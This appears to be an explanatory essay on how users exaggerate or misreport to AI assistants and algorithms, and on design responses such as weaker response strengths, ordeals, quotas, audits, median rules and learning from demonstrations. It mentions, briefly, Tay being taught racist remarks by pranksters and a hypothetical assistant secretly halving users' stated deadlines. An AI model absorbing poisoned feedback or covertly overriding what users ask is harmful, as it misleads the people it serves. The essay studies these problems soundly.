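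A constant correction can't account for differences in how much people exaggerate. At a strength of 0.59, a score of 2 may come from an honest user with a need of 2 or from a user with a need of 1 whose readiness to game is 1.7, and the assistant has to treat them alike. To justify a weaker response, the designer therefore needs to know how much overstatement varies from person to person. An audit that finds only that people overstate their urgency by half an hour on average is not enough.

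Exaggeration wastes people's time even when everyone exaggerates equally. An earlier version of the field study described below, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), notes that predictions can stay accurate while people put a great deal of effort into gaming them. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the effort a user puts into exaggerating is mβ²γ/2. With m and average readiness both at 1, this effort is 0.50 under the naive rule, 0.23 at the fixed point and 0.17 under the committed rule. The designer in the model ignores this effort, and one who counted it would respond more weakly still.

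### What honest users pay

A constant that cancels the average exaggeration also reduces how much need the assistant credits to people who never exaggerate. If average readiness is 1, the committed rule's constant is −0.59², or −0.35. An honest user whose need is 2 above the mean has a score of 2, and the assistant credits them with 0.59 × 2 − 0.35 = 0.83.

That is 1.17 too little. About 0.82 of the shortfall comes from the muted response, which affects everyone with that much need, and 0.35 comes from not exaggerating. A colleague with the same need and a readiness of 2 gets 1.53. An honest user's need has to be 0.59 above the mean for them to get the help intended for someone with average need.

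The next table compares what the assistant credits to honest users under each rule, after the designer has corrected the constant.

| True need | Naive | Fixed point | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | −1.00 | −0.47 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Moving from the fixed point to the committed rule helps honest users whose need is less than about 1.3 above the mean and hurts those with greater need. The average loss does not show this difference. A company that cares particularly about honest users in serious trouble might prefer the fixed point, or even a stronger response, and accept more error overall.

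A signal that is harder to inflate helps these users much more than any choice of strength. If manipulability were a quarter as high, the best committed strength would be 0.91 and the honest user with a need of 2 would get 1.61. A designer often has several signals that differ in manipulability, and Frankel and Kartik suggest weakening the response most for the signals that are easiest to manipulate. For example, if the length of someone's credit history is harder to change than how much of their credit they are currently using, credit scores could give the length relatively more weight.

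### A field experiment with 1,557 phone owners

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this approach on real people in Kenya. Lenders there offer small loans through phone apps and base the loan size partly on how applicants use their phones, so borrowers have a reason to work out which habits get them larger loans. The researchers cite a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who studied one lender's decisions for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

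Financial rules prevented the team from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to what it inferred about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, surveyed them about their income and other characteristics, and recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use. In some weeks participants got a flat payment, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In others, the researchers paid each person for a randomly chosen behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. They judged how hard each behavior was to manipulate by how much it changed when they paid for it.

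Some behaviors were far easier to change than others. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability also found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th. The behaviors that were easiest to change on average also varied most from person to person when the researchers paid for them, and this kind of variation makes behavior less informative.

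In the last phase, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for instance, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned one of two rules. The standard rule used LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only the most useful predictors, and took behavior as fixed. The robust rule used the estimated costs to predict how people would react, and minimized the error after that reaction. The researchers also randomly decided whether to show people the rule and a calculator for working out their payment.

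The standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each call made and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, since high earners called more and sent fewer texts. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents for each call but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It dropped the count of texts received and added a deduction of 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening. Evening texts were somewhat harder to manipulate.

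This table gives the typical error across all the characteristics, measured as the root-mean-square gap in dollars between what the app paid and what it should have paid.

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal phone use, no reward for changing it | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward offered, rule shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |
| Researchers' prediction for rule shown | 7.78 | 4.02 |

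The robust rule did slightly worse when nobody had a reason to manipulate it, as expected of a flatter rule. When people could see the rule, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 19 cents and could easily have been due to chance. Compared with keeping the standard rule hidden, showing it to people raised the error by 23 percent, while switching to the robust rule and showing that raised it by 9.3 percent.

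Secrecy protected the standard rule fairly well, mainly because people guessed wrong. When participants knew only what the app was looking for, 61 percent of the estimated changes in their behavior went in the direction opposite to the one the rule rewarded. A hidden urgency score might get the same protection for a while, but each challenge in Kenya lasted only a week, and office workers can share what they learn for months.

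The 11 percent gain is probably larger than a designer would find for a randomly chosen target. Björkegren and colleagues (2026) explain in their online appendix that they favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed enough to compare, and that this may have selected cases more sensitive to manipulation. They also greatly overestimated how much manipulation would damage the standard rule, so their method was better at choosing between rules than at forecasting the size of the error. Phone use was a weak guide to income to begin with, explaining only about 3 percent of the variation.

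The experiment's standard rule was naive, and the researchers never refitted it to data from people who were gaming it, so the experiment did not compare a committed rule with a fixed point. The results show that anticipating manipulation works better than ignoring it, and this step also produces most of the gain in Frankel and Kartik's example. The evidence for the extra benefit of committing to a strength below the fixed point comes from theory and simulation.

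An office could copy the method on a small scale by giving teams different response strengths and checking the true need behind a sample of requests. Suppose scores match checked needs in teams where the assistant ignores the scores, but in teams with a response strength of 0.5, the standard deviation of the gap between score and need is 0.6 times the standard deviation of need. Dividing 0.6 by 0.5 gives 1.2, which is Frankel and Kartik's k, defined as mσ_γ/σ_η. If need and readiness to game are uncorrelated, the best committed strength β solves 2k²β³ + β = 1, which gives 0.54.

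A survey may provide a rough first estimate. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to predict how far Kenyans would change various behaviors for money. The costs implied by their answers correlated at 0.30 with those from the experiment. In simulations, rules based on the survey clearly reduced the error for income but made almost no difference for intelligence.

### Why it is hard to keep to a weaker response

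A developer who commits to a strength of 0.59 will keep seeing evidence that 0.74 would be better, because the logs come from users who have adapted to 0.59. A test on those logs would show the loss falling from 0.29 to 0.26. But if the developer switches to 0.74, users will exaggerate more once they notice that urgent wording brings more help, and the loss will rise to 0.37. A trial that ends before they notice will also make the change look beneficial.

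Routine retraining works the same way, even if nobody intends it. If developers regularly refit the assistant to recent signals and checked outcomes, it tends towards the fixed point. If they train on signals without ever checking needs, the assistant may not get even that far, because the data don't show how much people are exaggerating. GPT-5's router had some protection from this because OpenAI also trained it on measured correctness, which users can't inflate by switching models.

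Retraining may also never settle on one strength. In the worked example, refitting to the latest data converges only if k is below 2. At k = 3, the strength ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. Users exaggerate so much under the strong response that the developer nearly ignores their signals after the next refit. They then exaggerate so little that the developer goes back to responding strongly. The loss alternates between 5.24 and 0.76, while committing to a strength of one third would keep it at 0.56.

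Björkegren and colleagues found a similar cycle in a simulated case with three signals, where a thousand rounds of retraining brought no improvement. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. When the task was predicting intelligence, retraining eventually did worse than not retraining. Retraining works better when it keeps the old data. In a simulation from the 2020 version, retraining on all the data collected so far cut the loss from 3,961 to 4.4 in three rounds. After a hundred rounds the loss was 2.1, still above the robust rule's 1.94.

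Competition between providers has much the same effect as retraining. Frankel and Kartik give the example of credit scores. Borrowers adapt to what banks in general reward, so a single bank that gives scores less weight won't make borrowers more honest and will lend less accurately than its rivals. People who use several AI assistants may likewise develop one habit of wording requests. If users have all adapted to the fixed point of 0.68, a provider that alone drops to 0.59 raises its own loss from 0.32 to 0.33. If every provider dropped to 0.59, each would have a loss of 0.29. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a government might step in or that firms might coordinate.

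A company with one assistant for its own staff is in a better position, because the staff learn from how that assistant responds to them. It can keep the response strength as a fixed setting, outside the parts of the system that it retrains, and tell staff what the setting is. To review the setting, the company should compare teams that have used different strengths for some time, because logs from a single strength will almost always make a higher one look better.

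### When a weaker response is a mistake

The case for responding less strongly than the fixed point depends on people with the same need exaggerating by different amounts. If users with greater need always find it easier to send a stronger signal, and nothing else affects how easy it is, refitting can lead to a separating equilibrium, where need can be inferred exactly from the score. In the worked example, if readiness to game rises one for one with need, refitting settles at 0.62 with no loss, and any weaker response would only make the help less accurate.

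A weaker correlation between need and readiness reduces the benefit of committing but doesn't remove it. When the correlation is 0.5, the fixed point is 0.64, with a loss of 0.151, and the best committed strength is 0.61, with a loss of 0.145. An office might reasonably decide that such a small difference doesn't justify the effort of committing.

The correlation can also be negative. For example, someone in a crisis may write a plain request while a colleague with time to spare writes a moving one. Exaggeration then narrows the gap between their scores, and a stronger response can widen it again. If k is 0.25 and the correlation is −0.8, the best committed strength is about 1.14. This is higher than the naive rule's strength, so a designer who merely discounted the naive rule would move away from the best strength. The best strength is still below every positive fixed point, which Frankel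 and Kartik prove for any correlation short of a perfect one.

The designer may also want to know how ready a user is to game. Some users exaggerate more because extra help would do them more good, and a designer who defines need as the gain from help should count that. Frankel and Kartik consider a designer who wants help to match a mixture of η and γ. With m = 1 and no correlation between η and γ, the best response is stronger than the fixed point once γ makes up more than about 38 percent of the mixture. The same can happen if what users do to raise the score is useful in itself, as when they add details that help the assistant do the job.

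The model also fits poorly when signals take no effort to exaggerate. It assumes that each further step of exaggeration is harder than the last, which is plausible for a written request but not for a tick box. As m grows without limit, the best strength falls to zero, and the designer might as well remove the box. The model also assumes that users always want more help, but users who want a particular amount, like the earlier user whose claims the developers halved, may respond to a discount by doubling their claims. A test with two response strengths would reveal this, because scores would rise when the strength fell.

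Frankel and Kartik consider only rules that add the same amount of help for each step up in the score. In slides for a 2020 talk on the same work, they say that other rules can typically do better, although simple rules are easier to verify and to stick to. For example, if differences between extreme scores mostly reflect how dramatically people write, an assistant might respond normally to moderate scores but barely vary its help among extreme ones.

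## Asking questions, charging for requests and checking claims

A weaker response reduces exaggeration, but it also leaves honest people in serious trouble with too little help. A designer who finds that unacceptable can try to get better information instead. The assistant can ask questions, charge for urgent requests or limit their number, and the company can check some of the requests afterwards. All of these measures burden honest users, and the designer has to compare that burden with the harm exaggeration already does them.

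### Asking or guessing

Users leave a lot out of their requests, and an assistant has to guess the missing details or ask for them. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, built a model of this choice. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences, such as whether an email should open with a greeting. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each of a user's preferences departs from the group's with probability p. The assistant asks about k preferences and guesses the others from the answers and from what it knows about users in general. If it guesses B of them wrong, the user's payoff is

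U = n − k − B.

Answering a question is therefore as burdensome as one wrong guess. The next table gives the calculation for ten preferences, with p = 0.1 and 90 percent of users in the larger group.

| Average payoff | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the larger group | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Users in the smaller group | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| All users | 8.2 | 7.0 |

An assistant that maximises the average payoff asks no questions here and gives everyone what the larger group likes. It gets nearly everything wrong for the other tenth of users. If the groups were the same size, asking a single question would be worthwhile, because it would raise the average payoff from 5.0 to 7.4.

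The best number of questions changes if the assistant gives extra weight to the users it serves worst. Park and colleagues tested this on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, treating each person's top two as likes and the rest as dislikes. They counted each question as 0.3 times as burdensome as a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the best average result, but the best number rose to nine under a strong aversion to inequality and to all ten under an even stronger one. This increase depends on questions being only a fairly small burden. In the theoretical version, asking about everything leaves every user with a payoff of zero, and an assistant that considers only the worst-off users asks no questions.

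The model treats every answer as true, which is reasonable for a question about sushi, because people who lie get a lunch they don't like. But people have a reason to lie when asked "When do you need this?" if an early deadline moves their request up the queue. Questions are safest when their answers change the content of the help but not its amount or speed, as with the earlier question about what the meeting is for.

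Park and colleagues also assume that a question burdens all users equally, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A questionnaire is hardest on someone short of time, such as a person with ten minutes left before a meeting. If a question takes 20 seconds to answer, asking it about all 1,000 requests in the earlier audit would take 5.6 hours of staff time. Asking only about the 450 marked as urgent would take 2.5 hours, and people who never mark requests as urgent would not be asked.

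### Making urgent requests costly

A charge helps only if it deters exaggerators more than it deters people in need. In the office, a false mark saves its sender 5 minutes and a genuine one saves 40, so a form that takes 6 minutes to fill in should deter false marks but not genuine ones.

Writing about government benefits in 1982, the economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser made the general case for such burdens, which they called ordeals. Waiting in line or filling in forms produces nothing of value, but it can lead the people who need the benefit least to drop out. If a food bank makes everyone queue for an hour, someone who could earn $50 in that hour will probably stay away, while someone who could earn $10 may still come. More of the food then goes to poorer people, without anyone checking their incomes.

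Every ordeal that deters exaggeration also takes up honest users' time. Each of the audit's 360 false marks delays other people by 3 minutes more than it saves the sender, so preventing them all would save 1,080 minutes. Filling in the six-minute form for the 90 genuine marks would take 540 minutes, half of that. A form that took more than 12 minutes would waste more time than the exaggeration did.

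Ordeals can also be hardest on the worst-off, because the troubles that create a need often make the ordeal harder. The people a disability benefit is meant for may be unable to finish a long application, and a parent without childcare can't queue for an hour. In the office, a colleague who writes slowly in the company's language might need 20 minutes for the form. If she would lose only 15 minutes by waiting, she skips the form, although she needs the help three times as much as the typical exaggerator. Before introducing an ordeal, the designer should time it with the people likely to find it hardest.

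A fee is less wasteful, because somebody receives the money. The company could charge a team's budget the price of 8 minutes of working time whenever a member marks a request, then share the proceeds equally among all teams. Teams would pay for the delay their members cause. But a team with a large budget might hardly notice the fee, while a poorer one might go without help it needs more.

Some users are worse off simply because an algorithm maximises something they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who try to steer an algorithm designed to keep them engaged. One example is an engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot that charges per call. In the model, users decide deliberately whether to engage with what the algorithm offers, but impulse determines how long they stay. Tempting content holds them longest even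 when they would get more out of something else, so the algorithm keeps offering it.

To change this, a user has to turn down tempting content. If that content is worth 8 to the user and the better content is worth 10, refusing once loses 8 and then gains 2 at each later step. When the user's type is too uncommon to shift what the algorithm offers by default, refusing is worthwhile only if the user's effective planning horizon is longer than 5 steps. Users with a shorter horizon accept the tempting content, and the algorithm steers them.

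Shirali then adds a button that users can press, at a small penalty, to show that they aren't interested. Suppose pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 1 and tempting content holds people twice as long as the better kind. The user can now accept tempting content almost half the time and still show a lack of interest, which gives up about 4 + 1 = 5 instead of 8. The horizon the user needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Without the penalty it would fall to 3, so the user benefits from having a separate way to signal, and the penalty only reduces that benefit. It isn't needed to deter people who like the tempting content, since they have no reason to press the button.

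This theoretical result assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm knows users' strategies. With the button, users still need some foresight. Shirali notes that developers could instead change what the algorithm maximises, which would spare users the work. A company that runs its own assistant should try that first.

### When AI does the writing

A writing ordeal works only while writing takes effort. *Undermining Mental Proof* distinguishes two ways AI can reduce that effort. If AI makes a text equally easy for everyone to produce, the text no longer separates one kind of sender from another. If it halves everyone's effort, some difference remains, and so does some of the signal, but the difference may be too small to deter lying. For example, an honest user might need 2 minutes to describe a real deadline and a liar 6 to invent one. Halving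 both times leaves 1 minute and 3 minutes. Someone who saves 5 minutes by lying would be deterred by 6 minutes of writing but not by 3.

Job applications provide the best evidence so far, although they signal ability, not need. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short online jobs. Galdin said in Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers there get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable to them.

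The researchers had a language model score how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18, with most of the weight on signs that the applicant had read the post and tailored the text to it. They also estimated effort from the time between an applicant's first click on the job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half. Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals, even when comparing proposals by the same person. Among hired applicants, those who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

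| | Before ChatGPT | From March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that wins as much demand as a clearly better proposal (one standard deviation) | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point of score | 1.7 percentage points | none detected |

Proposal scores varied more than before, but employers could learn less from the differences. Proposals written by the tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023 scored 11.88 on average, and among these, the ones people spent longer on scored lower. Effort still predicted good results in 2024, but employers could no longer infer effort from the text.

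Galdin and Silbert also simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Employers lost almost nothing, because wages fell by 5 percent, while high-ability workers bore much of the harm. The simulation is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still paid some attention to proposals. Other things also changed after ChatGPT's release, including the average number of applications per job, which rose from 29 to 63.

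Other research suggests that the damage depends on what employers look at. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters, in which language models improved weaker applicants' letters most. This didn't bring applicants more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standardised passages that mattered less to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, use a model to show that applicants' access to AI can either increase or reduce mistakes in selection. It might reduce them, for example, if it helps capable people who write badly.

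In the office, requiring a paragraph of justification now mostly burdens people who write it themselves. A specific detail that somebody can check is more useful than such a paragraph.

### Limiting the number of urgent marks

A quota keeps urgent marks scarce no matter how easily people can write requests, and it deters false marks in the same way as the earlier limit on how often people may use them. Suppose everyone in the office makes 20 requests a month and gets 4 urgent marks. A user with four real deadlines can mark them all as urgent without filling in a form or proving anything.

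Like that limit, the quota fails when people's true needs differ. Three colleagues, for example, might have 12 real deadlines and 12 marks between them.

| Colleague | Real deadlines | Marks on real deadlines | Marks on other requests | Deadlines left without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

A quarter of the marks are false and a quarter of the deadlines go without priority, although there are exactly enough marks for every deadline. Moving Ana's three spare marks to Chloe would save 3 × (40 − 5) = 105 minutes. Chloe, the honest user with the most emergencies, loses time because of the quota, while Ana loses nothing by exaggerating.

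Luck has a similar effect even if everyone's average need is the same. If each request independently has a one in five chance of being urgent, a user will have more than four urgent requests in 37 percent of months. Over time, about 17 percent of urgent requests will come after the user has run out of marks. Users also don't know how many urgent requests they will have later in the month, so a cautious one may hold back a mark on the 10th and use it on something trivial on the 30th.

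Letting people carry unused marks into the next month reduces the losses from luck but doesn't help Chloe, whose job always brings more deadlines. Larger quotas for some jobs would help her, but they would give everyone a reason to describe their own job as one that qualifies. Colleagues could also trade marks for favours. Ana gains only 5 minutes from a spare mark and Chloe gains 40, so both would be better off if Ana gave Chloe the mark in return for a 20-minute favour. This brings back some of the trouble with fees, because Chloe has to do a favour to get help that Ben gets without one.

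### Checking claims afterwards

Checks can put the cost on liars alone. Suppose a lie gains its sender 0.2, as it did for the healthy sender in the water-bottle game when asking was free, and somebody checks one claim in ten. If the liar keeps the gain even when caught, the penalty has to satisfy

0.1 × penalty ≥ 0.2,

so it must be at least 2. In general, the penalty has to be at least the gain divided by the share of claims checked. An honest user never pays it if the checks are accurate. Honest users still lose some privacy if the checker reads their calendars, and the company has to pay for the checker's time.

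Large penalties aren't always possible. In the water-bottle game, a sender's whole chance of survival is worth at most 1, so no penalty could reach 2 and the receiver would have to check at least one claim in five. In the office, a lie that saves 5 minutes calls for a penalty worth 50. The obvious penalty is to take away someone's urgent marks for a while. A ban covering ten requests takes 50 minutes from a person who would have marked all ten falsely, but 120 or more from a person with three real deadlines among them. The ban is therefore harsher on anyone the checker wrongly accuses than on habitual exaggerators.

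Calendars miss some real emergencies, so false accusations are unlikely to be rare. Suppose a check catches 80 percent of the false claims it examines but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. To deter a lie, the penalty must now be 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8) = 2.5. The expected loss from an honest claim is then only 0.1 × 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.0125, but one honest claim in 200 receives the full penalty. Checking every claim would allow a penalty of only 0.25, which would fall on one honest claim in 20 and leave the expected loss unchanged.

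The accusations also become less reliable as the deterrent works, so a manager who judges the checks by their early accuracy will later trust them far too much. In the audit, people marked 1,800 genuine and 7,200 false requests out of every 20,000. Checking a tenth of these marked requests would wrongly accuse 9 honest users and rightly accuse 576 others. If the penalty then cut the false marks to 200, the same checks would still accuse 9 honest users but only 16 dishonest ones, and more than a third of the accusations would be wrong.

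If the company added a second, independent check with the same error rates and punished only people who failed both, the expected loss from an honest claim would fall to a sixteenth of what it was, even with the larger penalty needed to deter lies. The company should ask the accused person what happened before it imposes a penalty, because that is usually an independent check, while a second look at the same calendar is not.

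### Claims that nobody can check

A public chatbot can't look at a stranger's calendar or confirm that someone is a nurse. Anthropic's constitution, its January 2026 document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. It recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message in that context, then choosing the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use them to harm others, but other tasks are fine even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is small.

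In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people each write that they are a nurse and ask how much of a certain drug is dangerous, and 990 of them have good reasons for asking.

| Response | Benefit to the 990 | Harm through the other 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explain warning signs and where to get help | 792 | 50 | 742 |
| Give full details | 990 | 500 | 490 |

The middle response is best for the group, but because of pooling, each honest sender gets less help than they could have used. A real nurse can't avoid this by insisting, but better evidence can help. The constitution allows Claude to give more latitude on questions about maximum doses where it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, though Claude should bear in mind that people also pose as doctors. Claude should also scrutinize requests to loosen its behavior more than requests to be more careful, which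 makes sense because few people gain by falsely asking for caution.

The mix of people who send a message can change once the assistant's response to it becomes known. If word spreads that "I'm a nurse" brings full details, 20 more people with bad intentions may start writing it, and the total for full details drops from 490 to −510. The middle response still gives 642. A designer should therefore consider who will send the message after the policy has been in use for some time, just as a committed response strength allows for the exaggeration it will cause. Urgency claims usually need less caution. An assistant can put the main points in the first three lines of every report, which helps users who have a meeting soon without giving others a reason to claim they have one.

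OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's comparable document, in October 2026. The new version aims for models to use good judgment where their instructions run out. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. GPT should try to cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous request and ask for clarification as needed. It should use what it knows from earlier conversations without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of the request.

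The new version includes a rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if it is told that a task is only a simulation, a training run or a test, unless it has explicit instructions to do otherwise. A model often can't check such a claim. Believing it when it is false could do real damage, while the main downside of doubting an honest user is some unnecessary care.

The Model Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An office assistant that secretly halved every stated deadline would come close to doing this. It could instead tell the user, "I can do a short version now or a full one by four," and let the user choose. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A company that builds on one of these models should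 therefore use paired requests to test how it treats unverified claims.

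## Learning one model from many users who want different things

Most of the users described so far exaggerated to get more help than other people, or to get it sooner. The user who rated long answers 5 and short ones 1 was instead trying to pull a shared model towards their own taste. Such a model often has to behave the same way for everyone, so even people who want only good service may do this.

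Suppose three colleagues report how detailed the office assistant's summaries should be, from 0 (one line) to 10 (everything), and the developers set the assistant to the average. Their ideals are 2, 4 and 9, and each prefers a setting closer to their own. If all three report honestly, the average is 5. The colleague who wants 9 can raise it by reporting 10, and the one who wants 2 can lower it by reporting 0. If both do this, the average is 4.67, and the colleague who wants 4 can bring it down to 4 by reporting 2.

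| | Honest reports | Strategic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wants 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wants 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Wants 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 4 |

These strategic reports are an equilibrium because the colleague in the middle has the ideal setting, and the other two would like to give more extreme reports but have reached the ends of the scale. Developers who took the reports at face value would think the three far more divided than they are, since the variance has risen from 8.7 to 18.7. The moderate colleague has reported what the one who wants very short summaries would have said honestly. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) mentions the same tactic among people who rate a language model's answers.

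If the developers use the median (the middle report), the setting is also 4, but now nobody gains by lying. The colleague who wants 2 is below the median, so reporting 0 changes nothing, and reporting more than 4 would raise the setting. For the one who wants 9, reporting a higher number changes nothing, and reporting less than 4 would lower the setting. A rule is strategyproof if nobody gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof when the options lie on a line and each person has one ideal point and likes settings less the further they are from it in either direction.

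The two rules give the same result here only because the middle colleague could choose a report that brought the average to their own ideal. If the ideals were 2, 3 and 9, strategic reports would settle at 0, 0 and 10, giving an average of 3.33, while the median would be 3.

The median doesn't depend on how much people care. Suppose each point of unwanted detail wastes a minute a day for the first two colleagues, while the third has to answer auditors and loses 10 minutes a day for every missing point. At a setting of 4, the three lose 2 + 0 + 50 = 52 minutes a day. At 9, they would lose 7 + 5 + 0 = 12. The developers can't solve this just by asking people how much they care and weighting their reports accordingly, because everyone would then have a reason to say they care a lot. The median also works only if each person reports once. If the colleague who wants 9 opens two more accounts,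 the reports become 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9, and the median rises from 4 to 9.

### Why no voting rule is safe for every choice

Many choices about an assistant don't lie on a line. An assistant that finds a doubtful figure in a report, for example, could correct it, flag it or leave it alone, and colleagues might rank these options in any order. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. If people may hold any ranking and the rule is strategyproof, then either one person always decides or at most two options can ever win.

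Ordinary voting can reward people for misreporting what they want. If a colleague would most like the assistant to leave figures alone, but sees that only correcting or flagging them is likely to win, they do better to vote for whichever of those two they dislike less. Adding chance to the rule doesn't help much, because Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategyproof rule with a random element has to be a mixture of rules that limit the outcome to two options and rules that let one person choose from a set of lotteries.

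The theorem shows that someone could gain by lying in some situation, but not how often such situations arise or whether people would notice them. A developer can also avoid this result by restricting the question to one where lying doesn't help, as with the median, or by penalizing lies.

### When people demonstrate what they want

Fickinger and colleagues applied Gibbard's theorem to machines that learn from several people. In their multi-principal assistance game, which extends the single-user game described earlier, one robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs. The people first do a task themselves, and the robot infers their preferences from these demonstrations before it acts. If people care much less about the demonstration than about what the robot does afterwards, demonstrating amounts to voting. By Gibbard's theorem, any strategyproof rule without a random element then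 either lets one person decide or limits the robot to two courses of action.

One simulation of this used a 5-by-6 grid with three features. Two simulated people each gave the robot a route through the grid, and the robot pooled the routes and inferred a single set of preferences from them. The second person valued the first feature at 0.9, the second at 1 and the third at 0. The second person did best by giving the route they really liked when the first person valued only the first feature, but did better by giving a misleading route when the first person valued only the third.

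The misleading route works because the robot's method essentially matches the average of what it sees. If a user wants the robot to spend half its time on one kind of square and their partner spends no time there, the user has to spend all their own time there to bring the average up to half. If their partner has similar tastes, the user has little to correct. A user's honesty in one team is therefore weak evidence that they will be honest in another. In a companion paper, Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find the best misleading route quickly, so the robot isn't protected by the calculation being hard.

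People have less reason to lie when they have to use what they demonstrate. Suppose three colleagues vote on three report layouts, with ties broken at random. One of them values the layouts at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for the second and the third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average to that person, while a false vote for the second layout secures 0.4. If people instead vote by using a layout for their own next report, honesty is worth 0.5 from that report plus 0.33 from the vote, or 0.83, while lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80. According to calculations in the companion paper, the share of possible preferences that ever give a voter a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth with this change.

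It also gives a condition under which honesty is always best. Let β be the weight a person puts on their own demonstration relative to the robot's later action, and let rewards be whole numbers no larger than M. A false demonstration loses the person at least β, and the robot's action can't gain them more than M, so honesty is the best strategy if

β > M.

This holds whatever other people do and however the robot uses the demonstrations, but M has to cover everything the robot does afterwards. If the robot takes 40 steps worth up to 10 each, β has to exceed 400. If rewards can be fractional, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. Someone who barely prefers one option to another loses little by pretending to prefer the other, so small gaps make honesty harder to guarantee. In the companion paper's own grid, the strategic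 person had reason to be honest once β was above about 100.

A designer can also make misleading the robot less worthwhile by asking each person for many demonstrations. If the robot goes by each person's most frequent choice, a person has to choose falsely about half the time to mislead it. Suppose the best option is worth at most 1 and any other is worth at least 0.1 less. With more than 20 demonstrations, a person who misleads the robot loses more than they could gain from one robot action. But if the robot then acts 1,000 times, the same argument requires more than 20,000 demonstrations.

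This is a reason for the office assistant to learn from edits to documents that people then send. A colleague who cuts a summary to one line to influence the model has to send that one-line summary, whereas a thumbs-down has no such consequence. The deterrent is weak, however, if one edit affects thousands of later summaries. Twitter users faced no deterrent when Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from them in 2016, and pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

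Honest demonstrations may still not reveal what is best for the group. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would ever demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the robot could carry out each choice only the first time a person makes it, so that people work down their own rankings.

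### Users who want to be told apart

A service can avoid averaging by sorting users into types and treating each type differently. Users then have a reason to make themselves easy to classify. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a service that first shows users a mix of content, then bases its recommendations on what they consumed. The service's goals match its users' goals exactly, so any distortion comes from its uncertainty about each user's type.

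In the main example, a majority group and a minority group both like mainstream content, and each also has content of its own. The service assumes that people consume what they like. In equilibrium, majority users do watch what they like. Minority users avoid mainstream content, although they enjoy it, because watching it would make them look like the majority. They also watch everything aimed at their own group, including items they dislike.

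Each minority user who does this makes things worse for the others, because the service learns an exaggerated picture of the group and members who behave naturally become harder to recognize. Haupt and colleagues prove that, in a population with two kinds of user, each member of a group that distorts its behavior would be at least as well off if the whole group stopped.

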